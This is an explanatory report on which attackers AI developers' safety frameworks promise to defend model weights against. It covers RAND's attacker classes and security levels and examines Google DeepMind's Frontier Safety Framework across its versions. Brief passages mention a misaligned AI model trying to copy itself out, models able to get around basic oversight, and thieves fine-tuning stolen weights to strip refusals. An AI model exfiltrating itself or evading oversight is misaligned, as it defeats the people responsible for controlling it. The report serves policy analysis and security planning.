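# Which attackers AI developers' safety frameworks say they defend against

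## Safety frameworks, model weights and RAND's scale of attackers

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which abilities would make a model dangerous, how it will test for them, and what protections it will apply if it finds them. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could seriously increase the risk of a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. When a model reaches a threshold, the developer must apply both deployment safeguards, which limit what users can get out of the model while the developer runs it, and security measures, which keep people from copying the model or tampering with it.

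METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and the first one appeared that September. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published theirs, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eleven of the twelve include provisions on securing model weights; the exception is the framework of the Korean company Naver. The provisions vary a good deal in how they describe the attacker, and some barely do.

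### What a thief gains

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. For the leading models of 2024 they already ran to terabytes, but they are still files, so anyone who copies them out of the developer's systems (known as exfiltration) has the model.

Most deployment safeguards work only when the developer operates the model. Someone who runs a copy of the weights on their own computers avoids the filters that screen questions and answers and the monitoring that flags suspicious accounts, and the developer can't ban them. The copied model is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but whoever holds the weights can remove those refusals by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on examples they choose.

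*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues for the research institute RAND, has supplied much of the vocabulary for discussing the theft of model weights. According to the report, a thief who already has the weights needs only two more things. One is the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights themselves. The other is computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. By comparison, RAND cited estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The developer also cannot take the weights back. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about models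 from Meta and the French company Mistral.

RAND left out of its analysis any model whose weights the developer publishes, since guarding particular copies of a public file achieves nothing.

### Secure against whom

No developer can secure its model weights against every attacker, and the security it needs depends heavily on which attackers it plans for. RAND catalogued 38 routes by which an attacker might reach a model's weights, including unpatched software, guessed passwords, bribed staff, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. It judged eight of these to be probably out of reach for amateurs, professional hackers and criminal syndicates, but feasible for the best-equipped state operations. A company that plans only for criminals can ignore those eight, while one that plans for foreign intelligence services has to address them and may need to rebuild its data centres to do so. Both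 companies could truthfully write that they protect their weights with strong security measures, so that phrase doesn't tell readers which attackers a company plans for.

RAND made a related point about companies that set their own targets. Recent general-purpose security standards leave each organisation to define its own requirements, and organisations then arrive at "wildly different conceptions" of what robust security takes. That does little harm where a company mostly risks its own money. It is a problem where a theft would endanger people outside the company, because those people, and the governments that act for them, have no way to tell what the company's measures would withstand. What they need to know is the policy's attacker coverage: the set of attackers that its security measures are meant to stop. (The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls a developer's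 statement of this its Security Goal.)

### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, to give developers and governments a common scale. It consulted experts when defining the classes, and interviewed 32 experts for the report as a whole, including government security personnel, security industry specialists and staff of leading AI companies. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the definitions unchanged. The table condenses the definitions.

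| Class | RAND's title | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One, with some limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
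| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far less skill and money | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; the insider has significant access |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions, including spies and specialists in physical operations | One year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
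| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The figures are rough ceilings, so an operation belongs to a class if it is about as capable as the team described or somewhat less capable. Each class includes all the capacities of the classes below it. The budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, and a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5.

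RAND classifies operations, and only loosely the organisations behind them. A capable hacker group looking for easy victims is running an OC2 operation, while many of the world's best-known criminal groups reach OC3 when they commit to a target. State operations also fall at different levels. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. A promise to stop "state actors" could therefore refer to operations with budgets anywhere from $10 million to $1 billion, and how much a state spends depends partly on how badly it wants the model.

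### Five levels of protection

RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each is the protection a system needs against the attacker class of the same number, so SL1 corresponds to OC1. The levels are cumulative, like the classes.

RAND hedges its definitions of the security levels, and shorter summaries tend to omit the hedges. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers. The SL2 and SL4 definitions cover only "most" attacks, so an SL4 system can probably defeat most standard operations by leading institutions. The SL5 definition is more tentative, requiring only that one could plausibly claim the system would thwart most top-priority operations. Even a developer that has reached a level therefore expects some attacks of the matching class to succeed. Most of RAND's analysis of states also assumes that the attacker is a foreign government working in secret. If a company's own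 government is willing to use its domestic powers against it, the company will find its weights much harder to protect than the scale implies.

RAND places insiders in OC3, along with criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations and industrial spies. Insiders, such as a disgruntled employee or a senior member of the research team, have far less money and expertise than a syndicate but already have access to sensitive systems. RAND groups insiders with syndicates because robust defence against either takes comparable investment. The measures only partly overlap, and SL3 requires both sets.

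RAND says explicitly that SL2 does not cover insiders, and that they are one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Readers should take "SL2" in a safety framework to exclude both employees who steal the weights and criminal syndicates that target them, unless the developer adds these attackers by name. Google DeepMind has done so with its own level, Security Level 2+.

An insider who works for a foreign state is harder to place on RAND's scale. RAND's attack routes include bribery, extortion and placing agents as job candidates, and its definition of OC4 includes people trained in human intelligence. OC3 therefore seems to cover an employee who acts alone, while an employee whom an intelligence service has recruited or planted seems to count as part of that service's operation, at OC4 or OC5. A policy that promises to stop "insiders" without specifying which kind could mean either.

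### Goals and benchmarks

Each RAND level has a goal and a benchmark. The goal is that the system can probably stop an attacker of the matching class. The benchmark is a list of concrete measures that RAND estimates to be the minimum needed to meet that goal. Developers who cite the scale do not always make clear which of the two they mean.

RAND derived the benchmarks from the catalogue of attack routes. Experts rated how feasible each route was for each attacker class from 1 to 5, assuming the victim was an average technology company with commonplace security. RAND then placed defences against each route in the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use that route, meaning a score above 1, and adjusted the resulting lists with the experts over several rounds.

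At SL1 the list consists of ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication and a log of who has had access. SL2 keeps the weights on servers and off laptops, and adds outside security reviews and rewards for people who report flaws. SL3 adds an insider threat programme and software interfaces through which staff can work with the weights but cannot easily copy them. At SL4 the developer uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, and uses confidential computing, which protects data even while a processor works on it. SL5 calls for storing the weights on a completely isolated network. An attacker has to get through two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

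RAND wrote that these lists represent "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and that security teams should adapt them to their own systems. A developer might reach the SL3 goal by other means, or carry out every measure on the SL3 list and still miss the goal because a forgotten second copy of the weights is stored less securely. Extra effort in one area does not make up for a gap in another. For example, excellent software security does not stop a thief from bribing an engineer.

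The lists' reliability also depends on the level. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, while some wanted slightly more for SL3 and some slightly less. They disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A promise to implement RAND's measures is therefore fairly solid evidence of protection at the lower levels, but much weaker evidence at the top levels, where the stakes are highest.

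### Revisions and standards since 2024

RAND reissued the report in June 2024 with acknowledgements, corrected formatting and an addition to an appendix. A larger follow-up came in July 2026, when Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model. They kept the five attacker classes, renamed the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for weights, and added ISL1 to ISL5, for insights. A company can reasonably choose different levels for the two, and they give the example of a developer that pursues level 4 for its weights and stays at level 2 for its know-how. A bare "SL4" in a policy written after mid-2026 therefore doesn't make clear whether it covers weights or insights. They describe their framework as conditional rather than prescriptive, because it sets out what protection a given attacker would call for and leaves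 organisations to choose which attackers to plan for.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for the top level alone. Version 0.1 was written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in March 2025 that wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 if they choose to. Security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former security chief of Google DeepMind contributed, though according to the draft, a contributor's name does not signal endorsement. Its threat model repeats the OC5 figures. The draft adds to a long-established catalogue of controls from the US standards agency NIST, and it concentrates on work that takes years to prepare, such as secure buildings and specialised chips. The weights would sit in "enclaves" inside a network with no outside connection. A physical limit on outgoing data would be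 low enough to prevent a thief from removing the weights even if every other defence had failed.

The draft also widens what the level protects. RAND's 2024 report dealt only with the theft, copying or imitation of weights. Thiergart and colleagues add integrity and availability, and so cover sabotage. They also count a misaligned AI model that tries to copy itself out as a distinct form of insider threat, though this first version contains no measures specific to it.

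None of the sources cited here presents SL5 as something a developer can achieve today, so a safety framework that promised to stop the most determined states would be promising security its developer does not yet have. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not currently possible and would probably require help from the national security community. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, judges that current best practice at the leading developers falls short of SL5, and that on the default path AI will probably be able to automate AI research before anyone reaches it. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national effort to close the gap. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, gives an economic reason why companies will not do it alone: each further layer of protection costs much more than the last, while the benefit goes mostly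 to society at large.

### The thief and the misuser

Safety frameworks include a lot about dangerous people, but most of it is unrelated to the theft of model weights. The capability thresholds that METR collected show how precisely developers can describe these people. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerns novices with a basic relevant technical background. The equivalent threshold in the Anthropic policy in force at the time mentions undergraduate science degrees, and a higher one refers to moderately resourced state programmes. Google DeepMind writes of "low to medium resourced actors". Meta separates small cells of low or moderate skill from well-resourced groups of experts, and Microsoft grades a model's help by whether the person receiving it has a doctorate.

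All of these describe the misuser, the person whom the model would make more dangerous, rather than the thief. Someone who needs a chatbot's help to grow a pathogen is unlikely to be able to break into a well-defended data centre, but could get the model after someone else steals it. A criminal group could steal the weights and sell them, an angry employee could post them online, or an intelligence service could take a copy and then lose control of it. Because the stolen model is inexpensive to run, it can pass from a very capable thief to a very incapable user, so the misuser's limited abilities do not limit how capable the thief might be. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that algorithmic insights can pass in the other direction, since a thief without the computing power to exploit a stolen technique may sell it to someone who has it.

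For a threshold about helping novices, a developer could still reasonably argue that stopping criminals and insiders removes most of the danger, because they are more likely than states to sell or publish a stolen model. A state has strong reasons to keep the model to itself, and one with a weapons programme gains little from a model that mainly helps beginners. This argument seems plausible, but it relies on a guess about how carefully intelligence services protect stolen files, and outsiders can assess it only if the developer explains it.

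For models that automate AI research, the thief and the misuser are the same actor. Thiergart and colleagues treat a developer close to fully automated research as a main use case for SL5, because rival states would have strong incentives to acquire such a model. The state would steal the weights to use them itself. Whether the thief is also the misuser therefore varies by threshold, and a developer that describes only the misuser has not specified which attackers it defends against.

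### Three ways to specify an attacker

Developers that describe who might steal their model weights do so in one of three ways, or a mix of them. The sample sentences below are invented.

A developer can cite a level on RAND's scale, for example by writing, "Once a model reaches this threshold, we will secure its weights at RAND's SL3." Because the scale defines each level in detail, including the attacker's headcount and budget, readers can compare the statement directly with those of other companies that use the scale. But the statement is ambiguous. The developer may mean that it expects to defeat OC3 attackers (the goal of SL3), that it will implement the measures on the SL3 list (the benchmark), or only that it has taken the list as guidance.

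A safety framework can name categories of attacker, as in "We will protect our weights against criminal organisations, terrorist groups and our own employees, but not against governments." Any reader can understand this sentence, and it states which attackers are excluded, which many policies don't. But each category covers a wide range of capabilities. "Criminal organisations" includes everyone from opportunistic OC2 attackers to a syndicate with a million dollars to spend, and "employees" includes both a contractor with a grudge and a senior researcher paid by a foreign intelligence service. Two companies could adopt the same sentence and build very different defences.

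A framework can also use general words and add a list of controls: "We protect our weights against internal and external threats through encryption, access controls and continuous monitoring." Taken literally, "internal and external threats" covers every attacker, and no developer could stop them all, so readers can't learn from it which attackers the company expects to stop. The list of controls is more informative because an auditor can check whether they exist, whereas a claim to withstand a certain kind of attacker is harder to check. A reader could also compare the list with RAND's benchmarks to guess at a security level, but the guess will be poor when the list is this general, because encryption, access controls and some form of monitoring all appear in the benchmarks by SL2 and again, in stricter versions, at the levels above.

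## Google DeepMind: recommended levels on the RAND scale

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses RAND's scale to specify which attackers to defend against. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a security level for each of five Critical Capability Levels and briefly explains each choice. The current version, 3.1, is dated 17 April 2026. Google announced it in a few lines added to an older blog post, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* by Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), which mentioned no later version as of July 2026. Those lines describe changes to how the company tracks and manages risk, but don't mention that Google also raised the recommended security level for three of the five Critical Capability Levels.

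| Threshold | What the model can do | Level | Attackers covered, on RAND's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear uplift, level 1 | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add severe harm | 2+ | OC2, with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups |
| Cyber uplift, level 1 | Helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add severe harm | 2+ | As above |
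| Harmful manipulation, level 1 (exploratory) | Systematically changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, enough to add severe harm | 2+ | As above |
| AI research acceleration, level 1 | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 | OC3 |
| AI research automation, level 1 | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 | OC4 |

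Of the levels Google recommends, only level 4 covers government operations, and Google recommends it only for a model that could replace Google's own AI researchers. Google does not recommend level 5 for any threshold, so it never commits to stopping a top-priority operation by a leading state.

Google presents the levels as recommendations for the whole industry. Each is its estimate of the minimum security that any frontier developer should apply at that threshold, and Google says its own security may often be higher. One of Google's own models passes the security part of the test for further development or release if its security reaches the recommended level, if Google judges its protection adequate on other grounds, or if Google judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

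Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below the critical ones and concern significant but not severe harm. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another covers models with enough situational awareness and stealth to get around basic oversight. Google DeepMind lists no RAND level for either, so readers can't tell from the framework which thieves the company plans for when a model has reached only a tracked level.

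### What Security Level 2+ adds to SL2

Google created level 2+, which is not on RAND's scale, by taking RAND's SL2 as a baseline and adding measures to "address risks from" two groups: insiders, and well-resourced outside attackers who don't work for a state. These measures address a gap in SL2, which is meant to defend against lone professionals and does not cover insiders.

Google DeepMind says the extra measures may include a dedicated team for insider risk, and background checks and identity verification for people with sensitive access. Google might also inspect training data for signs of tampering, and process untrusted inputs only in sandboxes, which are sealed-off environments where malicious code can do little damage. Red teams would simulate attacks by well-resourced adversaries, and a round-the-clock operation would respond to incidents and search for intruders who had not set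 off an alarm.

The red teams would imitate adversaries including "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's name for skilled groups that stay hidden in a network for long periods. Many of these groups work for governments, so Google would be rehearsing against some attackers that level 2+ does not name. This is sensible, but it does not widen the level's stated coverage.

The two groups that Google named are hard to distinguish from RAND's OC3, the class of attackers that SL3 is meant to stop. If 2+ fully protected against these groups, it would be equivalent to SL3. But Google treats level 3 as a separate, higher level, so 2+ must offer less than full protection against them.

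Part of the shortfall is that Google's claim is weaker than RAND's. RAND defines an SL3 system as one that can likely thwart an OC3 attack. Google's 2+ measures "address risks from" the same attackers, which could mean that they would likely thwart an attack or only that they would make theft somewhat harder. Google ties its numbered levels to RAND's goals, but the only one of those goals that can apply to 2+ is SL2's, which concerns weaker attackers. Google has not indicated, even roughly, how often an OC3 attack on a 2+ system should fail.

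Levels 2+ and 3 also differ in their measures. In a footnote, Google DeepMind explains that level 3 may combine the 2+ measures with others that prevent unilateral access, harden infrastructure and stop data from leaving. Preventing unilateral access means that no employee can get at the weights alone. The 2+ examples mostly screen people in advance or detect trouble once it starts. An engineer with legitimate access might fall out with the company and decide to publish a model. A background check done years earlier would have found nothing. The insider risk team may notice odd behaviour, and the incident team may catch the copying in progress, but if both act too late, the weights will be permanently public. At level 3 the engineer would probably need a colleague's approval first, and so would a criminal group that had taken over the engineer's account.

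Some barriers of this kind may exist below level 3. Google mentions hardening interfaces to unreleased weights as an example of security that matters for all its misuse thresholds, but does not assign it to a level. Google also counts background checks, which are on the 2+ list, among its existing baseline controls when it discusses employees who might misuse a model.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, lists the new level, 2+, among the update's main improvements, particularly when AI companies face growing concern about insiders. It does seem to be an improvement on plain SL2. But although 2+ names groups of attackers, only level 3 includes a promise to defeat them.

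### RAND's goals without RAND's lists

In another footnote, Google DeepMind adopts the goals of RAND's levels but not the benchmarks, which are RAND's lists of concrete measures. It uses "level 3" to mean controls and detection "generally aligned" with RAND's SL3. It also cites RAND's caution that the lists are not a compliance regime.

There is a good case for not tying the levels to a fixed list of security measures. RAND built its lists around the weaknesses of an average technology company with commonplace security. Google designs many of its own chips and data centres, so it may have better ways to reach the same goal. Google also expects the measures behind each level to "evolve substantially" as research on AI security continues, so a fixed list would become outdated.

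Outsiders could verify Google's security more easily if it had adopted the benchmarks. An auditor could then go down the list and check, for example, that staff can work with the weights only through approved interfaces. To verify the goal of SL3, the auditor would have to show that ten experienced professionals with $1 million and several months would probably fail to steal the weights. Google subjects its security infrastructure to penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, and uses the results to improve it. The framework does not commit Google to publishing those results or to having an outside body confirm that it has reached a given level.

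Outsiders can check whether Google has declared that a model reached a threshold and whether it has named the level of protection it applied. Beyond that, the main public evidence would be a known theft. The absence of known thefts is weak evidence of good security, because competent spies try to avoid detection.

Other developers' policies have similar problems. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve companies before version 3.1 was released, found that vague commitments made it difficult to predict a company's decisions or to determine afterwards whether it had met its commitments. A company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of that version, objected that Google may involve outside experts "as needed" but does not specify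 when, in what role or with what information. It also found nothing on who inside Google can block a deployment.

### Chemical and biological weapons: the thief who sells

Google DeepMind recommends level 2+ for its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threshold. It says the theft, alteration or leak of a model that helps with these weapons could be highly damaging, because defences against some of them are difficult to build. It does not recommend a higher level because the people such a model would help most have low to medium resources and, in its view, are unlikely to pose a substantial theft threat at the level of RAND's OC3.

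The strongest version of this argument is that few groups both need a model's help to carry out a biological attack and are able to steal it. A small cell without a trained biologist needs the help but cannot break into Google. A group that can pay for an OC3 operation has up to a million dollars, and if it wanted a pathogen, it might do better to spend the money on a laboratory and trained staff. Stronger security would also slow down Google's researchers every day.

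But different people can meet the two conditions. A criminal group at the top of OC3 with no interest in weapons could spend its full $1 million on stealing the weights, then sell copies at $10,000 each and recover its money after 100 sales. Each buyer would need only $10,000 and some rented computing power, and could remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning it. The group could instead demand a ransom from Google, as ransomware gangs do with stolen customer records, and post the weights online for free if Google refuses to pay. Either way, the low-resourced actors whom Google describes would get the model without having to steal it. An angry employee with no budget could bring about the same outcome.

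Google could reply that criminals would avoid this trade. Several intelligence services would pursue a gang known to be selling help with biological weapons, and stolen financial data is safer to sell. The most likely buyer might be a rival AI company, which would keep the model to itself. The weights of a leading model also take up terabytes and need costly hardware, which would deter some amateurs. These points make the chain of events less likely, but they apply better to sales than to leaks, since one angry person can post a file on impulse. Google also doesn't give these reasons. Its published rationale covers who could steal the model but not who might receive it afterwards, even though the same passage lists a leak among the dangers.

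Security Level 2+ partly answers the objection, because its extra measures target insiders and well-resourced criminals, the most likely sources of a leak or a sale. But Google's rationale fits this level awkwardly. Plain SL2, which earlier versions of the framework recommended, would be enough if OC3 groups hardly matter for this threshold, and if they matter enough to justify the "plus", Google should explain why it doesn't recommend SL3. In the other four rows, it considers how stronger security could hold back innovation. It doesn't do so here, so its whole case for stopping at SL2+ depends on the claim about thieves.

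### Cyberattacks: can defenders adapt?

For the cyber threshold, Google DeepMind acknowledges that well-resourced states might be interested in a model that can greatly assist attacks. It still recommends level 2+, reasoning that automated cyber-defence and "social adaptation" could limit the damage if someone stole the model. It therefore considers higher levels, which would hold back innovation, "likely not warranted".

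The argument has force because software can be repaired. A model that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who maintain the code, and maintainers have the advantage of being able to check each change before they release it. Once users have installed a fix, that flaw is useless to anyone with a stolen copy of the model. There is no comparable fix for most pathogens, since a vaccine takes months at best. A leading state also already has skilled hackers, so a stolen model may add less to its abilities than to a small gang's.

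Google has taken steps that make this defence more credible. In July 2026 it reported that Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model specialised in finding vulnerabilities, performed significantly better than the ordinary 3.5 Flash when tested on undisclosed flaws in the system that scans new Chrome code (Google DeepMind, 2026). Google then released its more powerful Gemini 4 Argon first to a group of trusted cyber defenders, without the usual guardrails (Kovacs, 2026). Google credits the model with finding a critical flaw in software that hospitals around the world use. If defenders routinely get such models first, they will have fixed many of the most useful vulnerabilities by the time a thief obtains one some months later.

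However, Google describes adaptation as a response to exfiltration. Defenders can respond only to a theft they know about, and state operations are usually covert. Repairs also take time to reach old equipment, which hospitals, for example, keep in use for years. And a thief who has the weights can remove the safeguards, whereas Google gives a version without them only to defenders it has vetted.

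A model at this threshold could also weaken the protection around its own weights. Google judges cyber ability largely by how much a model would reduce the cost of a serious attack. For its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware and state espionage, and asked experts to estimate the cost of each phase. It then estimated how much of each phase AI could automate. RAND defines its attacker classes partly by budget, so if AI makes attacks much cheaper, a lone professional with $10,000 might manage what once took a syndicate. Security built to stop OC2 attackers before these tools existed would then stop fewer attackers with an OC2 budget. Google's own security staff would have the same tools, so either attackers or defenders could benefit more, but a fixed level becomes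 a less reliable measure of real protection as the tools improve.

Google's reasoning is a fair case against SL4, which would be needed to stop states but is expensive and disruptive, as long as defenders get comparable models early. Even if defenders adapt well, though, it is an incomplete case against SL3, which is meant to stop criminals and insiders, because Google gives no separate reason for declining SL3 here. Criminals would have an obvious use for a stolen cyber model in their own ransomware business, so for this threshold the OC3 group that steals the model could easily be the one that misuses it.

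### Manipulation

Google DeepMind reasons similarly about harmful manipulation. The threshold covers a model that could change people's beliefs and behaviour through conversation enough to cause severe harm. Google argues that such harm would develop more slowly and that society can defend itself against large-scale misuse, and it treats both as reasons against security measures that would substantially hinder innovation. It calls the threshold exploratory and expects that it may change substantially.

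Google does not say in its rationale who might steal the model. Governments that run influence campaigns are obvious candidates, and 2+ is not meant to stop governments. Slow harm gives people time to react only if they notice it, and the targets of a skilful campaign may not. Google also offers no evidence in the rationale that social defences would work against a model this persuasive. Little research exists on the risk, so Google's decision to treat the threshold as provisional seems more defensible than its confidence in those defences.

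### Models that speed up or automate AI research

Google DeepMind recommends stronger protection for models that advance AI research. It acknowledges that RAND did not design its scale for this case, but uses it as the most helpful reference available.

Google recommends level 3 at the acceleration threshold. It warns that a thief with unrestricted access to the model could progress much faster to still more powerful models, which might make it harder for society to adapt to AI and govern it, with lasting consequences. Google argues against a higher level because a research speed-up would come from systems of models built into a company's workflows, so a thief who took only the weights would get part of the benefit.

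Google's argument about workflows is plausible for a criminal gang, which has no AI laboratory in which to use the model. It is much less plausible for a rival developer or a state-backed laboratory, which already has researchers, computing power and workflows. Google noted in its report on Gemini 3 Pro that most of its threat models for AI research involve well-resourced actors. Level 3 should stop a competitor that relies on ordinary industrial espionage, which RAND places in OC3, but not a standard operation by a capable intelligence service. The argument is therefore weakest for the state attackers that level 3 does not cover. If workflows matter as much as Google suggests, they also need protection, which a security level for weights does not provide. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues proposed levels for algorithmic insights in July 2026, three months after version 3.1, and these would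 be one way to provide it.

Google gives a stronger warning about automation. It says someone with the model and enough computing power could quickly reach capabilities far beyond those in the other thresholds, which could be catastrophic without an effective defence. Google therefore recommends "exceptional security" despite the cost, but insists that the whole field must adopt it. Level 4 may add measures to isolate the weights, strengthen data centres and reduce the number of points an attacker can reach.

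A model that could replace any of Google's AI research teams might well attract an OC5 operation, with up to a hundred times the budget of the attacks SL4 is meant to withstand. Thiergart and colleagues treat nearly this situation as a main reason to develop SL5. In Google's defence, no developer can reach SL5 today, and a company gains nothing by promising security it can't provide. Still, models at the threshold where Google expects the gravest harm are also the most likely to attract attackers that its recommended level isn't meant to stop.

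Google writes that it may wait until a model reaches a threshold before choosing specific measures, so that it can take account of the threats at that time. Its alert thresholds, which are set slightly below the critical ones, give some warning. That may be enough time to set up an insider risk team, but it may not be enough to reach level 4, since defending against intelligence services can require a company to rebuild its data centres.

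### What Google has reported for its Gemini models

A recommended level applies once a model reaches a critical threshold. In November 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any critical threshold. In cybersecurity it met the alert threshold, as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had. It solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in Google's older test set, but did not solve any of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), as quoted by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, reports that cyber ability increased further but remained below the critical threshold.

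Google applies mitigations if it cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold. It did this for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in the chemical and biological domain, until further analysis satisfied Google that the model was below the threshold. If the cyber or biological threshold had applied at the time of these assessments, the recommended protection would have been SL2, because SL2+ did not yet exist.

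For Gemini 3 Pro, Google wrote that it would continue to deploy mitigations against cyber misuse as a precaution. "Mitigations" can mean either security for the model's weights or limits on what users can do. Help Net Security's *Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (2026) reports that Google announced stronger safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber misuse when it released Gemini 3.6 Flash in July 2026. Those safeguards limit what users can do and do not protect the weights.

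Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the model against critical and tracked thresholds. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though some parts of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. On these findings, Argon would not call for level 3 or level 4, because the acceleration threshold requires a substantial speed-up that has already happened and the automation threshold requires a model that can replace whole teams.

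Google may exceed the recommended level or decide that something else is adequate, and the framework does not require it to publish the security level of a particular model's weights. Readers therefore cannot tell from a threshold result alone how well Google protects a model.

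## How Google DeepMind's levels changed from 2024 to 2026

Google DeepMind lists four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework. Version 2.0, in February 2025, was the first to match a security level to each threshold. Since then, Google DeepMind has raised levels once, in April 2026, and has not lowered any. But it has also rewritten the thresholds that trigger the levels and dropped two of them. The level numbers also changed meaning after the first version, so its "level 2" is not the same as "level 2" in later versions.

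| | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons; from 2.0 also chemical, radiological and nuclear | No level assigned | 2 | 2 | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | No level assigned | 2 | 2 | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | No threshold | 2 | 2+ |
| AI research acceleration | No level assigned | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| AI research automation | No level assigned | 4 | 4 | 4 |
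| Possible thieves whom Google mentions | "Well-funded adversaries", at the top level only | Low-resourced actors, as unlikely thieves | Low- to medium-resourced actors, as unlikely to pose a theft threat at the level of OC3 groups; well-resourced states | As in 3.0, plus insiders and well-resourced non-state actors |

### Version 1.0: Google's own scale

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind defined five security levels of its own, numbered 0 to 4, and gave a rough RAND equivalent for all but the lowest.

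| Google's level in 2024 | What it involves | RAND equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Status quo | Ordinary industry controls, such as multifactor authentication | None given |
| 1: Controlled access | Limited access to the raw weights of the most valuable models, and separation of development models from those in production | About 3 |
| 2: Lockdown of unilateral access | Nobody outside the core research team can reach raw weights alone, except where the business needs it | About 3 to 4 |
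| 3: High-trust developer environments | Developers who can still reach weights alone must use hardened workstations that log their activity closely | About 4 |
| 4: Advanced protection | People generally cannot reach the weights at all, even together, and Google's chips use confidential computing | About 5 |

AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an unofficial plain-text copy, gives the equivalent of level 1 as "L3.5", which is not a level on RAND's scale. Google's document has "L3" followed directly by a footnote mark, 5, and the copy runs the two together.

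Google based this scale on what its own staff could access. Restricting what one person can access alone mainly hinders a dishonest employee, or an outsider who has taken over an employee's account, though Google did not use the word "insider". Google said much less about outside attackers. It wrote that level 4 would make it hard even for "well-funded adversaries" to find and exploit weaknesses, and elsewhere it referred only to "bad actors" and "malicious actors".

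Google described the protections it could use but did not say which level any threshold called for, so a reader could not tell how it would protect a model that helped amateurs make biological weapons. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) explained that Google wanted to fit the protection to each threshold because stronger protection can slow innovation and reduce access to a model's abilities, but they left the choice of levels for later.

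Version 1.0 made a fairly firm commitment about timing. If a model set off Google's early warnings before suitable protections were ready, Google would pause development or deployment, or take other steps, such as more precise testing, to ensure the model did not reach a critical threshold without appropriate security. Google had not said what security was appropriate, so outsiders could not have checked whether it kept this commitment.

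### Version 2.0: a level for each threshold

In version 2.0 of its framework, Google replaced its own scale with RAND's. It recommended SL2 for three thresholds, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and two for cyberattacks. It recommended SL3 for a model that accelerates AI research and SL4 for one that automates it.

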